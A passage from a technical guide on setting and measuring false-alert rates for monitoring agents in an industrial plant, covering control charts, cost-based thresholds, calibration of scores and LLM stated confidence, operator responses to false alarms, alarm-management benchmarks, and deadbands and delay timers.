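- It counts each detected fault once but every false alert separately.
- It spreads false alerts evenly over time. In a real fleet, one hot afternoon could set off fifty machines together.

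Precision depends heavily on how the plant counts alerts. Suppose the agent repeats each true alert every ten minutes until someone repairs the machine five days later. Each detected fault then produces 720 alerts, and the 1.8 faults detected each week produce 1,296. If the vendor counts them all as true alerts, precision is 96%, even though the agent has found the same faults and raised the same 50 false alerts. A plant should count each fault once and group repeated false alerts that have a single cause.

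### How long detection takes

A fault usually develops over many readings, so the agent has more than one chance to catch it. Engineers describe this with the average run length, the average number of samples until an alert. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, an online guide to statistical process control, gives one formula for a stable process and one for a process that has changed:

*average run length when nothing is wrong = 1 ÷ probability of a false alert per sample*

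*average run length after a change = 1 ÷ probability of a true alert per sample*

A plant wants the first to be long and the second to be short.

The classic example is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart proposed in the 1920s. Engineers plot a measurement over time, draw limits three standard deviations ("three sigma") above and below its average, and investigate any point outside them. If the readings are independent and follow a normal curve, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, so a false alert occurs about once every 370 samples. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, an excerpt from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, says three-sigma limits are an accepted industry standard but calls their underlying risk of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary".

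A healthy machine with a reading every ten minutes would give a false signal every 370 samples on average, or about every two and a half days. The same limits would produce 194 false signals a day across the invented fleet. The interval between false signals varies widely, and a healthy machine has a 24% chance of giving one within its first 100 samples.

How quickly the chart detects a real change depends on the size of the change:

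| Shift in the average | Samples until a signal, on average | Time at one sample every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 7 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | About 1 hour |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 | 20 minutes |

Engineers can make the chart more sensitive by adding rules, such as a signal when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the average. According to NIST, a common set of these rules raises the false signal rate from one in 371 points to about one in 92, which would mean about 785 false signals a day in the invented fleet.

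These delays also show why a detection rate needs a time limit. After a shift of one standard deviation, each sample has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit. If the machine runs for another 24 hours before breaking down, the chart takes 144 samples and has a 96% chance of catching the fault. If the machine lasts only two hours, the chance is 24%. A vendor could truthfully report either figure, so the buyer has to say how much warning the plant needs, as CISA's fictional company did when it asked for 30 days.

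### Why correlated readings break these figures

A pump that is slightly warm now will probably still be slightly warm in ten minutes, so its readings are correlated. The figure of 370 is calculated on the assumption that each reading is independent of the one before.

Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, simulated a chart that monitors two measurements together, with limits meant to give one false signal in about 370 samples. In two of their examples with correlated readings, the chart ran for an average of 429 and 423 samples before a false signal when they estimated normal variation from the spread of all the readings, but only 46 and 21 when they used the differences between successive readings. Neighbouring readings resemble each other, so the differences between them understate how much the process normally varies, and the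 limits end up too tight. For a machine with a reading every ten minutes, 21 samples means a false signal every three and a half hours on average.

Vanhatalo and Kulahci found that ignoring the correlation could also make the limits too wide. The longer run lengths then meant fewer false alarms, but also slower detection of real shifts.

Limits based on too little data can also cause too many false alerts. Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, simulated charts whose limits came from 100 or 500 correlated readings, and most had a run length shorter than the intended 370. They also tested an earlier correction, designed for independent readings, that widens the limits so that only 10% of charts should fall short. With limits based on 100 strongly correlated readings (a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours), 35% did.

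Readings that don't follow a normal curve can have a similar effect. In one NIST example that uses counts of rare events, the chance of crossing the upper limit is 0.9% instead of the usual 0.1%. Vibration data can be lopsided too, because vibration cannot fall below zero but can occasionally jump.

Engineers should therefore treat 370 as a textbook reference value and count the false alerts in the plant's own records from healthy machines. If the fleet's 7.2 false alerts a day were independent, only about one day in 1,300 would have none. Many quiet days and a few with very many false alerts suggest a common cause, such as the weather or a faulty network.

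### The threshold that costs least

Engineers can choose the threshold by comparing what the two errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a machine is failing, given everything the agent knows about it. If the agent raises an alert, the expected cost is the chance that the machine is healthy multiplied by the cost of a needless inspection, or *(1 − p) × C_false*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p × C_missed*. The alert is cheaper when:

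*p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)*

This is the simplest form of a rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). It assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If a needless inspection costs $2,000 and a missed fault costs $198,000, the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 200,000, or 1%, so the agent should raise an alert even when the machine is 98% likely to be healthy. Similarly, Elkan describes a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

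Software often has a very different default threshold. The machine-learning library scikit-learn uses 50%, which its documentation describes as most likely not optimal for the task at hand. A machine with a 40% chance of failing is below that threshold, but with the costs above, not raising an alert has an expected cost of $79,200, compared with $1,200 for raising one.

Correct decisions also cost money, since a planned repair needs parts and labour. The plant can still use the simple formula if it counts the cost of each error as the extra cost over the correct decision in the same situation. For example, if a breakdown costs $210,000 and a planned repair of the same fault costs $12,000, the cost of missing the fault is $198,000.

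Elkan warns that people can easily measure costs from inconsistent baselines, and finds this mistake in a well-known bank loan dataset. The dataset assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, even though the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. A plant could make a similar mistake by counting avoided downtime both as a benefit of a true alert and as a cost of a missed fault. In the example, that would roughly halve the threshold, to 0.5%, and produce more false alerts than the real costs justify.

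At a threshold of 1%, most of the alerts near the threshold will be false. Out of 100 machines with exactly a 1% chance of failing, 99 are healthy on average. Inspecting those 99 costs $198,000, the same as missing the one fault would cost.

By this standard, the fleet's agent with a precision of 3.4% is a good investment. Its 50.4 false alerts a week cost about $101,000, and the 1.8 faults it catches save about $356,000. At the higher false-positive rate, needless inspections would cost about $1 million a week, while the savings would stay the same. Average precision is not enough to set the threshold, because an average of 3.4% may include many alerts with only a 0.5% probability of being a real fault. The plant would save money by dropping those alerts.

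The calculation also assumes that a technician inspects the machine after every alert. Someone who has found nothing wrong 28 times may be slow to inspect the next machine. If technicians inspected only one alert in four, and couldn't tell which alerts were real, they would catch 0.45 faults a week instead of 1.8. The threshold with the lowest calculated cost can therefore be a bad choice, and the plant also needs a limit on how many alerts people receive.

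### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule works only if *p* is a real probability. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, among machines it gives a 10% chance of failing, about 10% should turn out to be failing. Many models produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but are not calibrated.

One common reason is the training data. Because faults are rare, developers may train a model on equal numbers of healthy and faulty examples, so the model learns from a world in which half of all machines are failing. Elkan shows how to correct for this. The correction is easiest to follow with odds, the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault:

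*corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of a fault in the plant ÷ odds of a fault in the training data)*

Suppose such a model estimates a 90% chance that a machine is failing, or odds of 9 to 1, after training on data where the odds were 1 to 1. In a plant where 1 machine in 1,000 is failing, the odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. This is just below the 1% threshold, so the agent should not send an alert. The correction is valid only if the base rate alone has changed, meaning that healthy and faulty machines in the plant look like those in the training data.

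### Why a language model's confidence is not a probability

When a language-model agent states that it is "90% confident" that a bearing is failing, that number is harder to interpret than a vibration score. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned how people express certainty, which does not teach it how often such statements are correct.

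The evidence from 2026 mostly shows overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, with all three methods of asking for it. The paper attributes this to agents' inclination to justify actions they have already committed to. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found a related bias in six models, which gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence, and a plant could easily try this.

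In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) tested commercially available models and found that they were most overconfident on difficult tests but substantially underconfident on easy ones. An agent might therefore be too sure about an unusual gearbox noise and not sure enough about an obvious oil leak. A plant cannot correct both errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence figure.

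*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* concludes that stated confidence scores can still help sort cases from less to more likely, but should not be read as probabilities without recalibration. Even the ranking may fail with small models, which a plant might prefer because they can run on its own computers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters tend to report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. If nearly every case gets 95%, the scores provide little basis for ranking.

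Developers are also improving the calibration of the models themselves. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents a training method that improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a four- to sevenfold improvement from reading a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusting the stated confidence to match. The second method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack. Neither result shows that a model's confidence will be accurate for a particular plant's pumps, so the plant still has to check that accuracy itself.

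To do that, engineers compare the agent's past statements with what technicians later found. Suppose a language-model agent reads the maintenance notes for the invented fleet and states how confident it is that each machine has a fault. The engineers group the cases by stated confidence and count the real faults:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Real faults | Observed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
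| 90% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 50% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |

The ranking is right, but the numbers are far too high. If the plant applied its 1% threshold to them, it would inspect all 2,700 machines. Inspecting the bottom row would prevent about $1.6 million of losses, but the 1,992 needless inspections in that row would cost almost $4 million. After calibration, the agent would raise alerts only for the top two rows.

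The engineers should test the result on later cases that they did not use for calibration. They also need to find out what happened to machines that caused no alert, either by inspecting a random sample of them or by waiting to see which ones break down. Otherwise they cannot fill in the bottom row, where the decision is closest.

This takes a long time when faults are rare. The table contains 58 real faults, and at two a week the fleet needs 29 weeks to produce them. If the vendor replaces the language model during that time, the engineers have to start counting again, because a score of "90% confident" from the new model may correspond to a different probability of a real fault.

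## What false alerts do to operators, and what rate is acceptable

The threshold with the lowest calculated cost is a good choice only if people act on the alerts. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alert arrives, from reliance, which means leaving things alone when there is none. For example, an operator complies by inspecting a pump because the vibration agent raised an alert, and relies on the agent by skipping the usual look at the vibration trend because it has raised none. One would expect false alerts to weaken compliance and missed faults to weaken reliance.

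The distinction comes from Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students sorted items in a simulated production task using a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how often the warning was right, but kept responding to it until the end of the experiment even when it was worthless. So people don't simply learn an agent's error rate and act accordingly.

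### Responding to alarms that are mostly false

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) probably describes the most useful experiments for a plant. In four experiments, 256 students worked in the simulated control room of a chemical plant. About six containers of product a minute passed a quality detector, which showed a green light or a red alarm. The students decided whether to send each container back for rework while also doing sums to order chemicals.

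The detector always caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were bad, which moved the precision (the share of alarms that were real) from 10% to 90%.

| Experiment | Could students check an alarm? | What they did when most alarms were false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (56 students) | No | Many ignored them. At 10% precision, students ended up responding to about 16% of alarms |
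| 2 (80 students) | Yes, in about 8 seconds | They checked nearly all of them |
| 3 (60 students) | Yes, in about 14 seconds | They still checked most of them |
| 4 (60 students) | Yes, but they had an extra task to do | At 10% precision they ignored most of them; at 30% they still mostly checked |

The first experiment shows the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding after too many false alarms. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. This was sensible because they could not tell true alarms from false ones and lost as many points for responding to a false alarm as for ignoring a true one. If most alarms were false, ignoring them all gave the best score. In the invented fleet, the same behaviour would be very expensive, because a missed fault costs 99 times as much as a needless inspection.

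Giving students a way to check alarms almost eliminated the effect in the second experiment. Only two of the students whose alarms had 10% or 30% precision ignored more than half of them. Students with less precise alarms also responded correctly more often. At 10% precision, 98% of responses to alarms were correct, compared with 82% at 70% precision, where students more often trusted the alarm without checking it.

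Checking alarms took time from the other task. In the groups with a precision of 50% or less, students averaged about 61 completed chemical orders when they could check alarms and 75 when they could not. The fourth experiment shows what happens when people don't have time to check. A plant that relies on operators to check doubtful alarms therefore needs to give them a nearby independent reading and time to look at it.

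The participants were paid students who worked in blocks of about 13 minutes and knew exactly how often the alarms were right. Operators have more training and more to lose, but they also get tired and seldom know an agent's precision. The lowest precision in the experiments was 10%, about three times the 3.4% of the better agent in the invented fleet. That students kept checking at 10% doesn't show that technicians will keep checking at 3.4%.

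### What people do when there is no alarm

Students also reacted to missed faults, and it took fewer missed faults than false alerts to change their behavior. In the second experiment, hardly anyone checked a green light when it was right 98% of the time. When it was right 93% of the time, students checked about 40% of green lights, but only about 9% when they had the extra task.

According to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, an earlier experiment by Gérard and Manzey directly compared blind compliance with alarms and blind reliance on their absence. Cutting the precision of alarms from 90% to 70% reduced blind compliance by roughly a quarter. Blind reliance fell by about as much when the share of silences that were correct dropped from 98% to 93%.

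That makes missed faults look more damaging to trust, but Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) concluded the opposite in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no help. The other three had a voice alarm meant to sound when the gauge left its safe range. The alarm was always right for one group and wrong in 32 of 80 trials for the other two, one of which had only false alarms and the other only missed failures.

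| Group | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect alarm | 0.42 seconds |
| Alarm that missed failures | 0.88 seconds |
| Alarm that gave false alarms | 1.91 seconds |

The group with false alarms would have responded faster with no alarm at all. Even after a genuine alarm they took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds in the group with misses, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also kept the target centred less well than the group with the perfect alarm, even when no alarm was sounding. The false alarms seem to have led them to watch the gauge during silence too, although they had no reason to, because their alarm never missed a failure.

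Later studies disagree about this. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms affected reliance, but they cite studies that did, including *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler. Dixon's groups had only eight students each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with the question unsettled, a plant can conclude that false alerts slow people down even when the next alert is real.

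Operators learn little from experience about whether the agent misses faults, because real faults are so rare. The hypothetical fleet produces 504,000 scores and two new faults a week. When the agent raises no alert, it is almost always right, but the same would be true if it were unplugged. Operators who trust the agent because it has been right for months may only be seeing that machines seldom break. The daily sensor check and the technicians' rounds provide better evidence.

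### What the 70% figure measures

People who design alerting systems often cite 70% as the minimum useful reliability. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which covered 16 studies and 35 comparisons between people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly helped and negative if it significantly hurt, then fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

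The review measured reliability as accuracy, the share of all cases that the aid judged correctly. Accuracy is misleading when faults are rare. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the invented fleet's agent is about 99.9% accurate, but only 0.36% of its alerts are real. The review's figure is therefore not a minimum for precision, the share of alerts that are real.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis for the US aviation regulator, using 12 studies and 34 comparisons. It measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was statistically significant. The line now crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval was 39% to 72%. The paper found no reliable relationship between precision and how much the aid helped.

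Rein and colleagues also point out that the crossover depends entirely on two of the 12 studies, the only ones in which people did worse with the aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the later, published version of the joystick experiment.

Air traffic controllers have a tool that predicts when two aircraft will come too close, and Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether it was accurate enough to show on the main radar screen. The tool passed comfortably if they counted all the pairs of aircraft for which it had correctly raised no alert, and failed if they counted none of them. A vendor can improve a reliability figure in the same way, by adding easy cases.

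In Schuler's more recent analysis of 22 studies, for every 10 percentage points that precision rose, people followed alarms without checking about 7 points more often, and they checked less. Above a precision of about 70%, they followed alarms without checking more often than they checked them. This figure describes when people stop checking rather than when an aid becomes useful, and its similarity to the earlier figure may be a coincidence. Only three of the studies had data on how often people checked alarms.

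These experiments give good reasons to keep false alerts rare, but they don't establish a minimum precision that a plant could copy into a specification.

### Alarms before two refinery accidents

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that the operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The investigators said there were too many alarms and they were poorly prioritised. They also blamed the misleading valve signal, screens that gave no overview of the process, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running.

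A fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers on 20 September 2022. The US Chemical Safety Board counted more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 51 every ten minutes. It concluded that the alarms distracted the control room operators and contributed to delays and errors. But the fire started after workers drained flammable naphtha from a vessel onto the ground, and the board also criticised how the refinery prevented overfilling and managed abnormal situations.

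In both cases the investigators mainly complained that there were too many alarms, not that the alarms were false. During a serious upset, hundreds of measurements can cross their limits for good reason. An agent with perfect precision could add to this alarm flood by correctly reporting what the operators already know.

### The alarm benchmarks

Three documents give limits for the number of alarms: the US standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the industry guide EEMUA 191. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) puts their figures in one table, of which these are the most relevant rows:

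| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes, per operator console | About 1 on average | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Less than 1%, with up to 5% sub-optimal | More than 5% |

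An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. A stale alarm is one that has stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours. The average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the time an operator needs to understand the problem, correct it and see the process recover. The IChemE Safety Centre says the figures suit large process plants with central control rooms and other sites may need to adjust them.

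Siemens' *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014) said operators in many control rooms received an average of one alarm a minute, ten times the target of one every ten minutes. It also reproduced the daily figures from the 2009 edition of the US standard, which called 150 alarms a day per operator very likely to be acceptable and 300 the maximum manageable, based on at least 30 days of data. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, which is rounded up to 150.

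The IChemE table draws on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. The second edition of IEC's standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), came out a year after the table. Engineers should check the current edition of each document before writing the table's numbers into a procedure.

These benchmarks limit how much work alarms create, whether the alarms are true or false, and none of them sets a false-positive rate. Suppose two control rooms each receive 144 alarms a day, and nearly all are real in the first while 130 are false in the second. Both meet the benchmark average, but operators in the second have learned that alarms are usually false.

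The benchmarks also leave out alerts that are not alarms, so a plant could meet the targets by sending all its doubtful alerts to an engineer's inbox, where they might go unread.

### An alert allowance for one agent

Engineers can still use the benchmarks to work out how many false alerts one agent may send. They choose a share of the operator's 144 alarms a day and divide it by the number of healthy cases the agent checks:

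*highest acceptable false-positive rate = false alerts allowed per day ÷ healthy cases checked per day*

For the invented fleet, with 72,000 scores a day and all the alerts going to one operator, this gives:

| Share of the 144 alarms | False alerts per day | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 14.4 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 72 | 0.1% |

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would take up half of the operator's capacity. At ten minutes per alarm, 72 false alerts would take 12 hours each day.

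Existing alarms also count toward the 144. Suppose the control room already averages 120 a day, which leaves 24. Three agents with 7.2 false alerts each would use 21.6 of those, not counting their true alerts. A fourth would push the total over the target, even though each agent uses only 5% of it. One person therefore has to manage the total, because each agent's owner will see only a small, reasonable share.

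A daily average can also hide a burst of alerts. The fleet's 7.2 false alerts a day add up to about 50 a week. If hot weather caused all 50 within ten minutes, the average would be the same, but the operator would receive five times the maximum for any ten minutes. The limit on time in flood would not reveal this either, because ten minutes is only 0.1% of a week. An allowance therefore needs a limit on peaks as well as on averages. In the invented plant, no single agent may send an operator more than two alarms in ten minutes, and the system combines any others into one message that lists the machines.

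Choosing 5% is a judgement. A plant might give a larger share of the allowance to an agent that protects a reactor than to one that saves steam. It should leave some unused, because the operator needs spare capacity when the process is upset and the agents are most likely to be wrong.

### Three meanings of an acceptable rate

A false-alert rate can be considered acceptable if operators have time to handle the alerts, if enough of the alerts are real for operators to keep responding, or if the alerts save more money than they cost. The same agent's rate can be acceptable by one of these tests but not by another.

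The fleet's better agent has a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It passes the workload test, using 5% of the allowance, and the cost test, since it saves far more than its needless inspections cost. But only 3.4% of its alerts are real, so it would fail almost any test based on precision.

Suppose the maintenance manager insists that half the alerts must be real, and the engineers raise the threshold until they are. The agent now raises only 0.9 false alerts a week, but it also catches only 0.9 faults instead of 1.8. If technicians inspect a machine after every alert, the results are:

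| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per week | 50.4 | 0.9 |
| Faults caught per week, out of 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Precision | 3.4% | 50% |
| Net saving per week | $255,600 | $176,400 |

The manager's rule makes the alerts much more pleasant to receive but costs the plant $79,200 a week, so on these figures the lower threshold is clearly better.

If technicians lose patience and inspect only one flagged machine in four, at random, the net saving at the lower threshold falls by three quarters, to $63,900, and the higher threshold becomes a much better choice. The two thresholds save the same amount if technicians respond to 69% of alerts at the lower threshold and all alerts at the higher one.

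The plant can measure that response rate from its work orders. If technicians inspect 95% of the flagged machines, the manager has little reason to demand more precision. If they inspect only half, the cost calculation is wrong because it assumes a response rate the plant doesn't have. The plant needs to keep measuring after the first few months, because people may respond well to a new system and then gradually stop.

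Workload is best used to cap the number of alerts, since an operator who has no time cannot respond to even a valuable one. Within that cap, the best way to set the threshold is by expected cost, provided the calculation uses the plant's actual response rate. A minimum precision is useful mainly where the plant cannot measure the response rate, or where one ignored alert could be disastrous.

### An engineer's queue, an operator's alarm and an automatic shutdown

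The right limit also depends on what happens after the alert. The invented plant uses these starting values, which are judgements that the engineers expect to change:

| Where the alert goes | Main limit on false alerts | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's queue | The engineer's time and the cost of inspections | Up to 10 a day; a precision of a few per cent is acceptable |
| Operator's alarm | The alarm allowance and the operator's willingness to respond | 5% of the allowance for each agent; at least 30% real if the operator can check quickly, 70% if not |
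| Automatic shutdown | Lost production and the risks of stopping and restarting | One false shutdown in five years |

An engineer can read a queue at a convenient time, start with the highest scores and compare each machine's trend with last month's. At 20 minutes each, 7.2 false alerts a day take 2.4 hours, which is worthwhile if the engineer catches most of the faults before they become expensive. But a queue is suitable only for faults that develop slowly, because a warning that a machine will fail in 30 minutes is useless if the engineer reads it the next day.

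An alarm interrupts whatever the operator is doing, so it needs a stricter limit. The 30% in the table comes from Manzey's fourth experiment, in which busy students still mostly checked alarms at that precision but ignored most of them at 10%. The 70% comes from the first experiment, in which students who could not check alarms responded to nearly all of them at 70% precision. These values are reasonable starting points, but the plant should replace them when it has data on its own operators.

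For the fleet, the precision limit is much stricter than the workload limit. The agent catches 1.8 faults a week, so if 30% of its alarms must be real, it can raise only 4.2 false ones a week. The workload limit would allow 50. The better agent's alerts should therefore go to the engineer's queue, even though the operator would have time for them.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on its cost. Schuler describes a rule for this, which becomes simpler with the extra costs from the previous section, if *C_false* now means the cost of acting on a false alarm. Checking before deciding is the cheapest choice when:

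*cost of a check ÷ C_missed < precision < 1 − (cost of a check ÷ C_false)*

Suppose a check takes $50 of an operator's time, stopping a healthy machine costs $10,000 and missing a fault costs $198,000. The operator should check whenever the precision is between about 0.03% and 99.5%, which is practically always. At these costs, operators would be right to check almost every alarm at 10% precision, which Manzey and colleagues called "over-checking" when students did it. The rule assumes that the check is always correct and that the operator has time for it.

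Sometimes operators have no time to check an alarm, or nothing to check it against. Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response in such cases if more than half the alarms are real, since people would follow nearly all of them anyway. If most alarms are false but missing a real one could be catastrophic, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm. Pilots already follow such a rule when their collision-avoidance system signals them to climb or descend.

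The 50% rule for automation makes sense if both mistakes cost the same, as they did in the experiment, but in a plant they rarely do. Suppose the invented plant wants software to stop a compressor when it detects a serious fault. A false shutdown costs $99,000 in lost production, and a missed fault still costs $198,000. Under the cost rule, the software should stop the compressor only when the probability of a fault is above 33%, compared with 1% for a $2,000 inspection. A probability between 1% and 33% therefore justifies sending a technician but not stopping the machine.

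Nobody screens out false automatic shutdowns, so the plant also limits how often they may happen. If the software checks the compressor once a minute, one false shutdown in five years is one in about 2.6 million checks. A test of a few weeks could not confirm such a low rate, so the plant would have to run the software for a long time without letting it stop anything, and count the shutdowns it would have caused.

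This limit does not apply to the reactor's emergency shutdown, which stays in the separate safety system. Software that can stop a compressor is no longer a monitoring agent, so the engineers have to move it to at least tier 3 before they connect it to the motor.

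## Ways to reduce false alerts, and what each costs in detection

The simplest way to reduce false alerts is to raise the threshold, but in the invented fleet that halved the number of faults the agent caught. Most other methods add information, such as earlier readings, a second sensor or the state of the plant. They can remove many false alerts with less loss of detection, but nearly all of them delay or suppress some alerts for real faults.

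### Deadbands

A deadband is a gap between the value that raises an alert and the lower value that clears it. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests LLM agents on a simulated chemical plant, uses the standard rule. A high alarm with limit *L* and deadband *h* turns on when the reading reaches *L* and turns off only when the reading falls below *L − h*.

A deadband prevents chattering, in which a reading that hovers near the limit turns the alert on and off repeatedly. Suppose the example pump's vibration averages exactly 7 millimetres per second, its alert threshold, and random noise moves each reading by about 0.2. The pump then sets off a new alert every 4 readings on average without a deadband, and every 46 readings with a deadband of 0.4.

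A deadband does not delay the first alert, because the upper limit stays the same, but it keeps alerts on for longer. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, gives the share of time that a healthy signal spends in alarm:

*share of healthy time in alarm = p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂)*

Here *p₁* is the chance that a reading is above the upper limit, and *p₂* is the chance that it is below the lower limit. A wider deadband makes *p₂* smaller, so the pump sets off fewer separate alerts but spends more time in alarm. While it is in alarm, a new fault on the same pump cannot raise a second alert. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, describes a partial remedy called a re-alarm time. If an alarm stays active for that long, the system raises it again as if it had just occurred.

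### Delay timers

A delay timer holds back an alert until several consecutive readings have crossed the threshold. If 1% of a healthy machine's readings cross it and the readings are independent, the chance that three in a row do so is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. In the hypothetical fleet, with 72,000 scores a day, requiring three in a row would reduce false alerts from 720 a day to about one every two weeks.

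Correlated readings make this calculation inaccurate, as they do for control charts. Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni (2017), in *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes*, point out that feedback control creates strong correlations even in a process that would otherwise have none. If a reading above the threshold has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance of three in a row is 1% × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%, so the timer does very little to reduce false alerts.

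With a reading every ten minutes, waiting for three adds at least 20 minutes. It often adds much more, because the count starts again whenever a faulty machine gives one reading below the threshold:

| Chance that a faulty machine's reading crosses the threshold | Average wait without a timer | Average wait for three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
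| 20% | 50 minutes | 26 hours |

These figures also assume independent readings. A timer most delays the detection of weak faults, including those that have only just begun. Adnan criticises the common belief that a ten-second timer delays every alarm by about ten seconds. In one of his examples from an oil-sands plant, settings that detected one fault after an average of 2 minutes took 17 minutes to detect a milder one.

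Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculated such delays with Markov chains, which describe how a system moves between states such as "no alarm", "one reading above the limit" and "alarm". Adnan's thesis applies the method to a flow measurement from the oil-sands plant, with one reading a second. He chose the threshold so that the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy time with the alarm on) equalled the missed-alarm rate (the share of faulty time with it off):

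| Readings in a row to raise or clear the alarm | False-alarm rate and missed-alarm rate, each | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.19% | 1.3 seconds |
| 3 | 0.64% | 2.8 seconds |
| 4 | 0.11% | 4.4 seconds |
| 5 | 0.02% | 6.4 seconds |

The threshold matters as much as the timer. With a textbook three-sigma limit and a four-reading timer, the same measurement produced almost no false alarms, but the alarm was off for more than 90% of the faulty period.

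Adnan's calculations assume independent readings. Tulsyan and colleagues dropped that assumption and simulated a reactor whose behaviour changed over time. With a timer of 5 samples, the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates were each about 16%. They fell to 6% with 15 samples and 2.4% with 25 samples, which took 15 minutes. The two processes differ in other ways, so correlation between readings may not explain the whole gap, but engineers should not expect every signal to improve as quickly as the table shows.

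Tulsyan and colleagues also reproduce the industry guidelines' starting values for alarm timers, which are 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for level and temperature. They stress that these values are not optimal for any particular process. In the invented reactor, where a fast failure does harm within two minutes, a 60-second timer on the temperature alarm would use up half of that time.

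A less strict timer raises the alarm when, for example, three of the last five readings are high, instead of requiring five high readings in a row. On Adnan's flow measurement, with the same threshold for both rules, it raised the alarm in 4 seconds on average instead of 6. The missed-alarm rate fell from 24% to 16%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 1.2% to 4.7%.

Engineers can also average recent readings before comparing them with the threshold. In one of Adnan's simulations, averaging eight readings cut false alarms from 39 to none and missed alarms from 263 to 31, but added six seconds of delay. Averaging works well against random noise, but it can smooth away a short, real pressure surge.

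Delaying an alert helps more when false alarms are brief. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive care study in which a 14-second delay halved false alarms and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%. Refinery gas leaks are a harder case. The most balanced settings in *Wireless Gas Leak Detection and Localization* (2026) detected 55 of 60 leaks, with 7 false alarms in three days and an average delay of 108 seconds. The paper's goals are a delay under one minute and at most one false alarm per plant per month. These goals conflict because a longer observation window reduced false alarms but increased the delay.

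### Thresholds that follow the operating state

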